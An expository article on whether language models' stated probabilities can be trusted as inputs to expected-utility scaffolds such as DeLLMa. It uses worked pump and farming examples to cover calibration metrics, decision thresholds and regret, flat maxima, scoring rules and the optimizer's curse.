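# How reliable language models' stated probabilities are as inputs to expected-utility calculations

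## Stated probabilities and the expected-utility calculation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. When asked how likely a pump is to fail this year, it will usually answer with a figure, such as 15%, or a phrase, such as "unlikely". This answer is a stated probability, which research papers mostly call a "verbalized probability" or "verbalized confidence". Expected-utility theory, the standard account in economics and statistics of how to choose under uncertainty, ranks the available actions by how good their possible results are, weighting each result by its probability. A programmer can write code around the model (a scaffold) that asks it for the probabilities, combines them with a measure of what each result is worth, and picks the action with the highest total. Whether that choice can be trusted depends largely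 on the probabilities, which come from a text generator rather than from a statistical record of pumps.

### The calculation

Call the circumstances that a decision-maker cannot foresee the states of the world, and write P(s) for the probability of state s. The utility U(a, s) is a number for how good it is to have taken action a if s turns out to be the true state. The expected utility of the action is then

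EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. The theory's advice is to take the action for which this total is highest.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents all the damage from a failure, an unprotected failure causes a loss of 100, and the model states a 15% probability of failure. Buying the precaution has a utility of −10 whatever happens, while holding off has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × 0 = −15, so the scaffold buys it. If the true probability was 6%, holding off had an expected utility of −6, which is better than −10. The difference of 4 is the scaffold's regret, the expected utility lost by choosing with the wrong probability instead of the right one. The arithmetic was correct, so debugging the code would not have revealed the mistake.

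*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) writes the same formula with the agent's subjective probabilities in place of P. That is the right way to read the formula for a scaffold, because the code finds the action with the highest expected utility under the model's numbers.

Some researchers have the model do the arithmetic too. The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) include a worked case with the same structure as the pump example, in which the model can pay a fixed cost of 50 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected result is −50 if it pays and −60 if it doesn't, so it should pay. If the chance were 16%, not paying would come to −48, and it should not pay. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) gives the model a formula for expected utility and has it estimate the terms and look for the answer that maximizes the result.

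*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the regret of a model's decisions into belief loss, which comes from wrong probabilities, and an optimization residual, which comes from failing to pick the best action under the given utility function. Using code to select the action with the highest expected utility removes the residual but doesn't reduce belief loss.

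A simulation in *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much removing the residual helps. In an artificial coding task with 46 reachable states, a model estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes in one pass, and a solver used them to compute the best move in every state. The resulting plan took 29.94 minutes per task, exactly as long as a plan computed from the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves itself, the task took 32.96 minutes with quick judgments and 32.21 after reasoning. However, the setting favored the stated probabilities because Claude wrote the simulated world, including its true probabilities, and instances of Claude also supplied the estimates. The result therefore doesn't justify expecting the same agreement for probabilities about pumps.

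### DeLLMa, step by step

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked out an early scaffold of this kind in full. They call it *DeLLMa*, short for "decision-making large language model assistant", and report accuracy gains of up to 40% over competing prompting methods. In their running example, a California farmer with ten acres wants to know which fruit to plant for the most profit. The model gets the farmer's goal, the list of possible fruits, and a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report, with current prices and yields.

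The model first enumerates states by listing factors that could affect the result and a few values each factor might take. In the farming case there are 16 factors (climate, supply-chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield for each of seven fruits), each with three possible values. A state combines one value from each factor, so there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, states. The model is prompted for the three most likely values of each factor, so every other value gets a probability of zero before the model has stated any probabilities.

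The model states probabilities in the next step, forecasting. For every value of every factor, it must choose one of six phrases: very likely, likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, unlikely, or very unlikely. The code uses a dictionary to turn the phrase into a number. In Liu, Fu and colleagues' (2025) slides on *DeLLMa* for the ICLR machine-learning conference, "very likely" scores 6 and "very unlikely" scores 1. The code then normalizes the scores for each factor by dividing them by their sum, so that 1, 4 and 3 become 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

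Normalizing changes what the words mean. In one published run, GPT-4 called continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". Counting one point per phrase up the list, these score 6, 4 and 2, so the "very likely" drought gets a probability of only 50%. The scale also limits how low a probability can go. If the pump is entered as a factor with two values, the most lopsided answer the model can give is that failure is "very unlikely" and no failure is "very likely". The probability of failure is then 1/7, or about 14%, the expected loss is 14, and the scaffold buys the precaution. No choice of phrases would change that decision, however safe the pump. A user could write a different dictionary, and Liu and colleagues built theirs for crops and stocks, where such small probabilities matter less.

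Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, which supports the ranking built into DeLLMa's dictionary. Their numbers for "very likely" and "very unlikely" added up to about 96 on average, as did those for "likely" and "unlikely". Probabilities of opposites should add up to 100, so this suggests that the models treat the phrases as rough probabilities, whereas DeLLMa treats them as relative weights. The least stable word was "possible", which DeLLMa's list omits. The models put it at about 51 on average, and people at about 37.

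Once each factor has a distribution, the code calculates the probability of a whole state by multiplying the probabilities of its factors, as if they were independent. Liu and colleagues say they assume this for computational simplicity, but drought and a fall in the avocado yield are hardly independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample that shows how far off the product can be. It concerns successive steps of an agent's task, but the same arithmetic applies here. If one fair coin decides two events, each with a probability of 1/2, the product is 1/4. The true probability that both happen is 1/2 if they both happen on heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. The joint probability is therefore wrong in either case, even when the probability stated for each event is correct.

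The third step is to find the utilities. The code draws sample states from the distribution (64 for each action in the main experiments), pairs the same states with every action, and shows the language model these state–action pairs in batches of 32. The language model ranks each batch from best to worst for the farmer. The code extracts pairwise preferences from the rankings and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. This statistical model gives each state–action pair a score, and pairs with higher scores are more likely to be preferred in a comparison. The code uses these scores as utilities.

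The stated probabilities also enter the calculation through the ranking prompt, which looks like a flaw. The prompt repeats the probability phrases the model chose earlier next to the scenarios it has to rank, but a utility should depend only on how good an outcome is. In one published answer, GPT-4 justifies its top-ranked scenario partly by the drought in it being "very likely". Probability then counts twice, once in how often the code samples drought and again in how highly the model ranks scenarios with drought. The written explanation may not reflect what produced the ranking, so the size of the effect is unknown.

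The last step involves no language model. For each action, a program averages the utilities over the sampled states, then returns the action with the highest average (the argmax). The forecast affects these averages through how often each outcome appears in the sample. Continued drought appears in about half of the states because the model labeled it very likely. If the model had given it a weaker label, fewer of the sampled states would include drought, and the farmer might plant something else.

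### Three ways to get a probability from a model

DeLLMa gets its probabilities by prompting the model to state them. Researchers also treat two other quantities as a model's probability, and much of the literature compares the three.

One is the token probability. Before a model writes each token (a word or a fragment of one), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. Long answers then score low for being long, so *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead. For m tokens with probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, that is

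exp( (1/m) × Σ ln ℓᵢ )

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36 if we multiply the probabilities and 0.71 if we take their geometric mean.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made the basic objection to using token probabilities, which is that they measure uncertainty about how to word a claim. If a claim has many good paraphrases, each can have a low probability even when the model's answers all agree in substance. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt before them. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

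The other quantity is answer frequency. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples name the same city, the frequency is 0.7. Measuring this doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses answer frequency as the target when training models to state better probabilities.

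How often a model gives an answer when asked repeatedly is a suitable measure of probability for questions that already have an answer, but it works poorly for events that may or may not happen. A model that puts the risk of a pump failing at 15% can sensibly reply "no" all twenty times it is asked whether the pump will fail. A scaffold that used the frequency of "yes" would then assign the failure a probability of zero.

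Scaffolds therefore mostly ask the model to state a probability. The question can be about any event that a sentence can describe, and as Lin, Hilton and Evans point out, the method works with any model that outputs language, including those whose token probabilities are inaccessible. They also tested the "indirect logit", in which the experimenter puts a true-or-false question after the model's answer and reads the token probability of "True". That would also work for a claim about next year's pump, but only with access to the token probabilities. The stated probability, however, is just more generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties the written "15%" to any quantity that the model computed along the way.

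Many studies, including Kim and Kang's, measure a model's confidence that its own answer to a question is correct, whereas a scaffold needs the probability of an event in the world. The same measures of quality apply to both, based on whether the answer was right or whether the event happened, but a model that does well at judging its own answers may not do well at predicting events.

### Measures of quality

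Stated probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. If a model assigns a 70% probability to each of ten events and seven happen, it is calibrated at 70%. If only four happen, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. If seven of ten 90% forecasts come true, and nine of thirty 20% forecasts do, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125. The ECE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and as Lin, Lan and colleagues note, it changes with the number of bins and how they are drawn.

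Discrimination is how well stated probabilities rank events that happen above events that don't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Suppose two events happened, with stated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and two did not, with 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an event that happened with one that didn't, and in three of them the event that happened has the higher probability, so the AUROC is 0.75.

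Measured by AUROC, stated probabilities can do as well as answer frequency. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On mathematics questions, a single stated probability reached an AUROC of 0.713, frequency over two samples reached 0.705, and stated probabilities combined over eight samples reached 0.814. But AUROC depends only on how the probabilities are ordered. Dividing every stated probability by ten would leave it unchanged, but the pump's 15% would become 1.5% and the scaffold would stop buying the precaution.

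The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if the pump survives and 0.7225 if it fails. Statisticians call the score strictly proper because a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. However, the improvement can be tiny. When the true probability is 6%, a forecaster who says 15% can expect a score of 0.0645, and one who says 6% can expect 0.0564. Most comparisons between models would miss a difference of 0.008, even though saying 15% instead of 6% leads to the wrong decision about the pump.

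Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a group of 100 pumps, 15 will fail, and the costs are 10 and 100 as before. One forecaster knows only the overall rate and states 15% for every pump. A second can tell that 20 of the pumps are in bad shape and states 60% for those and 3.75% for the other 80. Both rates are correct, with 12 failures in the first group and 3 in the second. A third forecaster identifies the same bad pumps but states one tenth of the second forecaster's probabilities, 6% and 0.375%.

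| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC (ties count half) | Brier score | Precautions bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 15% for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.128 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sees the bad pumps | 60% for 20, 3.75% for 80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 20 | 500 |
| Sees them, states a tenth | 6% for 20, 0.375% for 80 | 0.135 | 0.85 | 0.136 | 0 | 1,500 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the owner choose between pumps. Its probabilities lead the scaffold to protect all 100, which costs twice as much as acting on the second forecaster's. The third forecaster discriminates well, but its probabilities are on the wrong scale. They lead the scaffold to take no precautions, so the owner pays for every failure, which costs even more. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe the standard way to split the Brier score into three terms, which the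 meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The first term measures miscalibration, the second rewards separating likely cases from unlikely ones, and the third depends only on the base rate. The first two forecasters' scores differ only in the second term, by 0.051.

A single fixed probability can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on addition and subtraction questions to state its confidence in its answers. They compared its stated probabilities with a constant chosen to fit the training questions. On new multiplication and division questions, the constant did about as well on the Brier score (0.153 against 0.155) and had less than half the calibration error (0.085 against 0.190). On another set, whose questions had several correct answers, the stated probabilities had a clearly better Brier score (0.220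 against 0.341).

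## How an error in a probability becomes a wrong choice

In the pump example, the scaffold lost 4 because the model stated 15% when the true probability was 6%. If the model had stated 9%, it would have overestimated the risk by half, but the scaffold would still have made the right choice and lost nothing. The loss therefore depends on the costs in the decision as well as on the size of the error. A short formula gives the exact loss for a choice between two actions.

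### The threshold and the regret

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* deals with choices between acting and holding, where acting is right if some event happens. Acting when the event doesn't happen (a false positive) costs cFP, and holding when it does (a false negative) costs cFN. Each cost is the loss compared with the best action in the same state. For the pump, cFP is 10, the cost of an unnecessary precaution, and cFN is 90, the 100 lost when the pump fails minus the 10 the precaution would have cost.

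If the event has probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × cFP and the expected cost of holding is p × cFN. Setting these equal and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

For the pump this is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1, so the scaffold buys the precaution whenever the model states 10% or more.

The regret comes from subtracting one expected cost from the other. Acting costs more than holding by

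(1 − p) × cFP − p × cFN = (cFP + cFN) × (p* − p)

When the true probability p is below the threshold, this difference is what the scaffold loses by acting. When p is above the threshold, the difference is negative, and its size is what the scaffold loses by holding. Writing q for the stated probability,

regret = 0 if p and q are on the same side of p*

regret = (cFP + cFN) × |p − p*| if they are on opposite sides

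With a true probability of 6%, the owner's regret from the pump decision is 100 × 0.04 = 4, as before. The choice depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below the threshold, so the owner's regret would also have been 4 if the model had stated 95%.

| True probability | Stated probability | Error (points) | Scaffold's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 45 | buys, correctly | 0 |
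| 6% | 9% | 3 | holds, correctly | 0 |
| 9% | 11% | 2 | buys, wrongly | 1 |
| 6% | 15% | 9 | buys, wrongly | 4 |
| 60% | 6% | 54 | holds, wrongly | 50 |

An error of 45 points causes no loss here, while one of 2 points changes the choice. But a small error can cause only a small loss relative to the stakes. When the choice is wrong, p* lies between p and q, so the distance from p to p* is no greater than the error, and the regret is at most (cFP + cFN) times the error. A two-point error can therefore cause a regret of up to 2 if the costs add up to 100, or up to 2 million if they add up to 100 million.

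The maximum loss also depends on the direction of the error. Overestimating the risk can lose at most cFP, a limit reached when the event had no chance of occurring, and underestimating it can lose at most cFN. For the pump, these limits are 10 and 90.

How precise a probability has to be depends on where the threshold is. In one of the paper's examples, a university can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. It should therefore offer support whether a model states 30% or 60%. The paper's experiments use five pairs of costs, with thresholds of about 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%. An error that turned 30% into 60% would change the choice only at the 50% threshold.

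### Flat maxima

Decision analysts have known for decades that many errors reduce expected value only slightly. If they plot a decision rule's expected value against its cutoff, the curve is often nearly level around its peak, which they call a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) derived this result in a fairly general form in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, and noted that people had already rediscovered it perhaps a dozen times.

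Their subject was experiments that pay people for correct answers, for example about which of two objects is brighter. A person answers "the first" when their probability for it exceeds some cutoff c, and the best cutoff is p*. Suppose that over many trials the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person with the wrong cutoff chooses wrongly only when the probability falls between c and p*. This happens in a share |c − p*| of the trials, and the average regret in those trials is half of (cFP + cFN) × |c − p*|. The expected loss per trial is therefore

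½ × (cFP + cFN) × (c − p*)²

If a correct answer earns one cent and a wrong one earns nothing, the best cutoff is ½, which earns 0.75 cents per trial. Moving the cutoff to ¼ or ¾ loses only 1/16 of a cent, or about 8% of the earnings. Even picking a new cutoff at random for every trial loses no more than 12%.

The result also applies to scaffolds. If a model's stated probabilities are all 25 points too high, comparing them with the right threshold leads to the same choices as comparing accurate probabilities with a threshold 25 points too low. In the one-cent game, that would cost the same 8%. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that eliciting exactly the right probabilities is unimportant, and suggested that flat maxima help explain why the world still functions despite so many bad decisions.

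The 8% loss becomes a 25% increase in cost if the game charges a cent for each wrong answer instead of paying a cent for each right one. The best cutoff then costs an average of 0.25 cents per trial, and the error still adds 1/16 of a cent. Utility has no natural zero, so neither percentage is more correct than the other. The pump's uneven costs make the effect larger. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, an owner who uses the right threshold pays 4.5 more per pump than one with perfect foresight. Stating every probability 25 points too low adds another 3.1.

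Much also depends on the probabilities being evenly spread. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that the curve becomes flatter still if most probabilities are either close to p* or far from it. But most may fall in the range where the error leads to the wrong choice. An owner with 100 pumps, each with a true probability of 6% and a stated probability of 15%, loses 4 on each pump. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also concede that losing a small percentage of a very large sum still means losing a lot of money.

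### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

The developer of a model can't know every threshold its users will face. One way to measure quality anyway is to average the regret over many thresholds. Take a decision with threshold t and scale the costs so that they add up to 1, which makes cFP equal to t and cFN equal to 1 − t. The regret is then |p − t| if t lies between the true and the stated probability, and zero otherwise. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average regret is the area of a triangle:

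∫ |p − t| dt, taken between p and q, = ½ (q − p)²

So the average regret is half the squared error. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the stated probability q, and the second is twice the average regret. When the pump's true probability is 6%, stating 15% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081, so the average regret is 0.00405, or about 0.4 when the costs add up to 100. The owner's actual regret was ten times that, because the owner's threshold was among the 9% of possible thresholds that lie between 6% and 15%.

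Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this way of reading scores to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971. They credit Mark Schervish with recognizing the integral as a sum over two-action decisions with different cost ratios. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that his method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule as a special case. (Flores and colleagues equate the Brier score with the average regret itself. Under the costs they define, the average is half the score, but a constant factor doesn't change which forecaster comes out ahead.)

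Other weightings of the thresholds produce other scores. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the weight as the probability of facing a decision with threshold t, multiplied by the expected stakes of that decision. Any such weighting gives a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if the weight is positive at practically every threshold. Constant weights give the Brier score, up to a factor. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. To see why, suppose the event happens. A forecaster who stated q would have wrongly held at every threshold above q, at a cost of 1 − t each time, so the total is

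∫ (1 − t) × 1/(t(1 − t)) dt, taken from q to 1, = ∫ (1/t) dt = −ln q

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50% and about 101 to a threshold of 1%, so stating 15% instead of 6% adds 0.040 to the expected log loss, while stating 59% instead of 50% adds only 0.016. Both errors are nine percentage points, so they add the same amount to the expected Brier score. Levinstein's example of a decision with an extreme threshold is fire insurance, where it matters a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%. He thinks the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't matter in practice for his house, though it might if the loss were large enough.

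A user who knows roughly where the thresholds lie can use a better measure than either score. Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use, and Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range. If the owner's thresholds could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, stating 15% instead of 6% produces an average regret of 2.7 when the costs add up to 100, compared with 0.4 over all thresholds from 0% to 100%.

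Evaluations often use measures that suit such decisions poorly. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, uses a single threshold of 50%. Probabilities of 6% and 15% both count as predicting that the pump won't fail, so they score the same. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, appearing in more than half of the papers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

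Flores and colleagues, following David Hand, also interpret AUROC as an average of regret over decision thresholds. For calibrated forecasts, those thresholds are distributed like the model's own stated probabilities, so which mistakes count most depends on the model being tested rather than on how bad each mistake would be for the person deciding.

### Calibration error and regret

The forecaster that stated 15% for all 100 pumps had an ECE of zero, but acting on its probabilities cost twice as much as acting on those of the forecaster that could spot the bad pumps. A low ECE therefore doesn't guarantee low regret when regret is measured against acting on the true probability of each case.

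The ECE does give a weaker guarantee, because, as *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) explains, it limits external regret, which is how much more a user could have gained by taking one fixed action every time. The owner who protected all 100 pumps paid 1,000, while protecting none would have cost 1,500, so the external regret was zero. Swap regret is a stricter standard because it allows a separate replacement for each action, such as holding whenever the scaffold outputs "buy" and buying whenever it outputs "hold". Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement would help in any decision problem.

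But published ECEs usually come from binned predictions, and binning can hide errors on both sides of a threshold. Suppose the model states 5% for 50 pumps that fail 15% of the time, and 15% for 50 pumps that fail 5% of the time. In a bin from 0 to 20%, the average stated probability and the failure rate are both 10%, so the ECE is zero. With a threshold of 10%, however, the scaffold makes the wrong choice for every pump and loses an average of 5 on each. Conversely, if the model states 95% for pumps that fail 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.35 but the scaffold loses nothing.

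One calibration measure tied to decisions is the calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu (2024) introduced in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. It is the most that a user could gain, in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1, by recalibrating the forecasts before acting on them. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that a low value guarantees low swap regret to anyone who takes the best action under the forecasts. The developer doesn't need to know the user's utilities to provide this guarantee.

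Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, instead start from a given set of users. They call forecasts "decision calibrated" if none of those users could tell the predicted distribution from the true one by looking at the results of their decisions. For a single pump owner, this means that the average stated probability must equal the failure rate among the pumps that the scaffold protects, and also among the pumps it leaves alone. Every protected pump has a stated probability of at least 10%, so if the forecasts meet this condition, the group's failure rate is also at least 10%, and protecting the group was better than leaving it unprotected. The forecasts in the example with bins would fail this test, because the protected pumps have an average stated probability of 15% and a failure rate of 5%.

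The advantage grows with the number of possible outcomes. Full calibration requires the true distribution to match every list of probabilities the model might state, and the amount of data needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. For Zhao and colleagues' recalibration method, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions. In their tests on classifying skin lesions and everyday images, the method led to better decisions than existing methods.

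Small violations of decision calibration cause limited losses. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that if the decision-calibration error is ε, swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L is an upper bound on how fast utility changes with the predicted quantity. However, neither approach requires a model to distinguish between cases, and the forecaster that states 15% for every pump passes both tests.

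### More than two states

A scaffold with many states adds up many products of probability and utility, so an error in one probability matters in proportion to the utility it multiplies. With p(s) for the true probability of a state and q(s) for the stated one, the error in an action's expected utility is

Σ (q(s) − p(s)) × U(a, s)

and its size is at most Σ |q(s) − p(s)| × |U(a, s)|.

Suppose the pump can work normally, leak at a cost of 20, or burst at a cost of 1,000. The true probabilities are 90.5%, 9% and 0.5%, and the model states 87.5%, 10% and 2.5%. Without the precaution, the true expected loss is 1.8 + 5 = 6.8, but the scaffold calculates 2 + 25 = 27. The two-point error on the burst accounts for 20 of the 20.2 difference. The largest error, three points on normal operation, contributes nothing directly because that state has a utility of zero. If the precaution costs 10 and prevents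 both kinds of damage, the scaffold buys it, with a regret of 10 − 6.8 = 3.2.

Moving the zero of the utility scale doesn't change the error in expected utility. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0, and adding a constant to every utility has no effect. Putting the zero halfway between the best and worst utilities gives a simpler bound on the error, which is half the range of the utilities times the sum of the absolute probability errors. Here the bound is 500 × 0.06 = 30, and the actual error is 20.2. The bound is useful when the worst outcome is mild, but when it is catastrophic, even tiny probability errors make the bound too loose to show which option is better.

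When the scaffold multiplies probabilities together, their relative errors multiply too. Suppose an accident that costs 1,000 happens only if a seal wears out, the alarm then fails, and nobody notices in time. The true probabilities, each conditional on the previous steps, are 10%, 20% and 40%, but the model states 20%, 30% and 50%, each ten points too high. The true probability of the accident is 0.8%, and the scaffold calculates 3%, which is 3.75 times too high (2 × 1.5 × 1.25). The scaffold would therefore pay 10 to prevent the accident, because it calculates an expected loss of 30 when the true expected loss is 8.

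When probabilities are multiplied, consistent overestimates produce a much larger error than random errors of the same size, which partly cancel. DeLLMa calculates the probability of a farming state by multiplying the probabilities of 16 factors. If each is 20% too high, the product is about 18 times too high (1.2¹⁶). If each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2 (1.2⁴), because logarithms turn the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum grow with the square root of the number of terms.

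### Choosing among many actions

When there are many actions, the scaffold picks the one with the highest estimate, and that estimate is likely to be high partly because of an error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose ten pumps are on sale at the same price. Each has a 10% chance of failing at a cost of 100, so the expected loss is 10 whichever one the owner buys. The model's stated probabilities are scattered around 10% with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimated losses then have a standard deviation s of 3. To find out how good the apparent winner looks, measure the errors in standard deviations, counting an error as positive if it flatters the pump. The probability that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative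 distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average of the largest error is

∫ x × 10 Φ(x)⁹ φ(x) dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the corresponding density. The winner therefore looks 1.54s better than it is. Here this comes to 4.6, so the scaffold reports an expected loss of about 5.4 when the real one is 10. The chance that the winner really is as bad as or worse than it looks is 1,023 in 1,024, since the only exception is when all ten errors are unfavorable.

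With three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the 2006 paper's figures for this effect, which were too low. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the published 0.22, even though the choice is correct 73% of the time. When they differ by three, it is 0.07, and the choice is almost always correct.

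If the ten pumps really are equally good, choosing the one that looks best causes disappointment but no regret. Regret arises when the scaffold compares that pump with an option outside the group. If the owner's existing pump has a known expected loss of 8, the scaffold will usually replace it with a pump whose expected loss appears to be 5.4 but is really 10.

It also arises when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one option has a true value of 1, which the scaffold knows exactly, and nine others each have a true value of 0, which it estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. At least one of the nine will appear better than the best option 79% of the time. The scaffold then picks a worse option only because its value is less certain.

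The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The best adjusted estimate is

m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (estimate − m)

This shrinks each estimate toward the mean, and shrinks noisier estimates more. If pumps of this type have an average expected loss of 10, with τ = 1 and s = 3, the multiplier is 0.1, so the estimate of 5.4 becomes about 9.5 and the owner keeps the old pump. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of equally noisy estimates, so with those it helps only in comparisons with an outside option, such as the old pump. It can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. In the example with nine noisy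 options, a scaffold that assumes τ is 1 and m is 0 halves their estimates, which cuts the chance of choosing one of them from 79% to 19%.

This works only if the scaffold has a measure of how noisy the estimates are, which the estimates alone don't provide. Their variance is τ² + s² on average, so a standard deviation of about 3.2 fits both τ = 1 with s = 3 and τ = 3 with s = 1. The multiplier is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. With 0.9, the estimate of 5.4 becomes 5.9 and the owner replaces the old pump. Asking the model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but doesn't reveal an error it makes every time. Estimating s properly requires comparable cases with known outcomes.

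If the model overestimates every pump's risk by five points, the error doesn't contribute to s or change the ranking, because the scaffold compares differences and the common error cancels. Errors that are only partly shared cancel in part. If the errors of any two of the ten estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the winner looks only about 0.49s better than it is, compared with 1.54s when the errors are independent.

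The same holds for errors in the probability of a state that affects several actions. The resulting error in the comparison of actions a and b is

Σ (q(s) − p(s)) × (U(a, s) − U(b, s))

so it depends only on how differently the state affects them. Suppose a model overestimates the probability of drought by 20 points at the expense of normal weather. If drought lowers the profit from one crop by 50 and from another by 45, the error shifts the comparison between them by only 1. It shifts the comparison with leaving the field empty by 10 for the first crop and by 9 for the second. An error in the forecast price of a single crop doesn't cancel at all. The pump owner's original choice had no such protection either, since an error in the probability of failure changed the expected loss of holding off and left the cost of the precaution at exactly 10.

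## Confidence scored against known answers

The expected regret from using a model's probabilities depends on how far off they usually are. In most measurements of this error, an experimenter asks a model questions with known answers, has it state its confidence in each answer, and compares the confidence with the share of answers that were right. This is quick and easy because thousands of questions already have answer keys and nobody has to wait for an event to happen.

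### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They sorted the questions into types, had GPT-3 answer 100 of each, and used its accuracy on a type as the target confidence for every answer of that type. Even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target, because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. The fine-tuned model was underconfident on new questions that were easier for it than the training questions, and the results suggest that it only stated percentages it had seen in training.

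Later researchers skipped this training and asked models directly for their confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested models tuned on human feedback and, according to Kim and Kang's summary, found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high and that agreement among sampled answers did better. Calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

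The reliability of models' stated confidence has improved since, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

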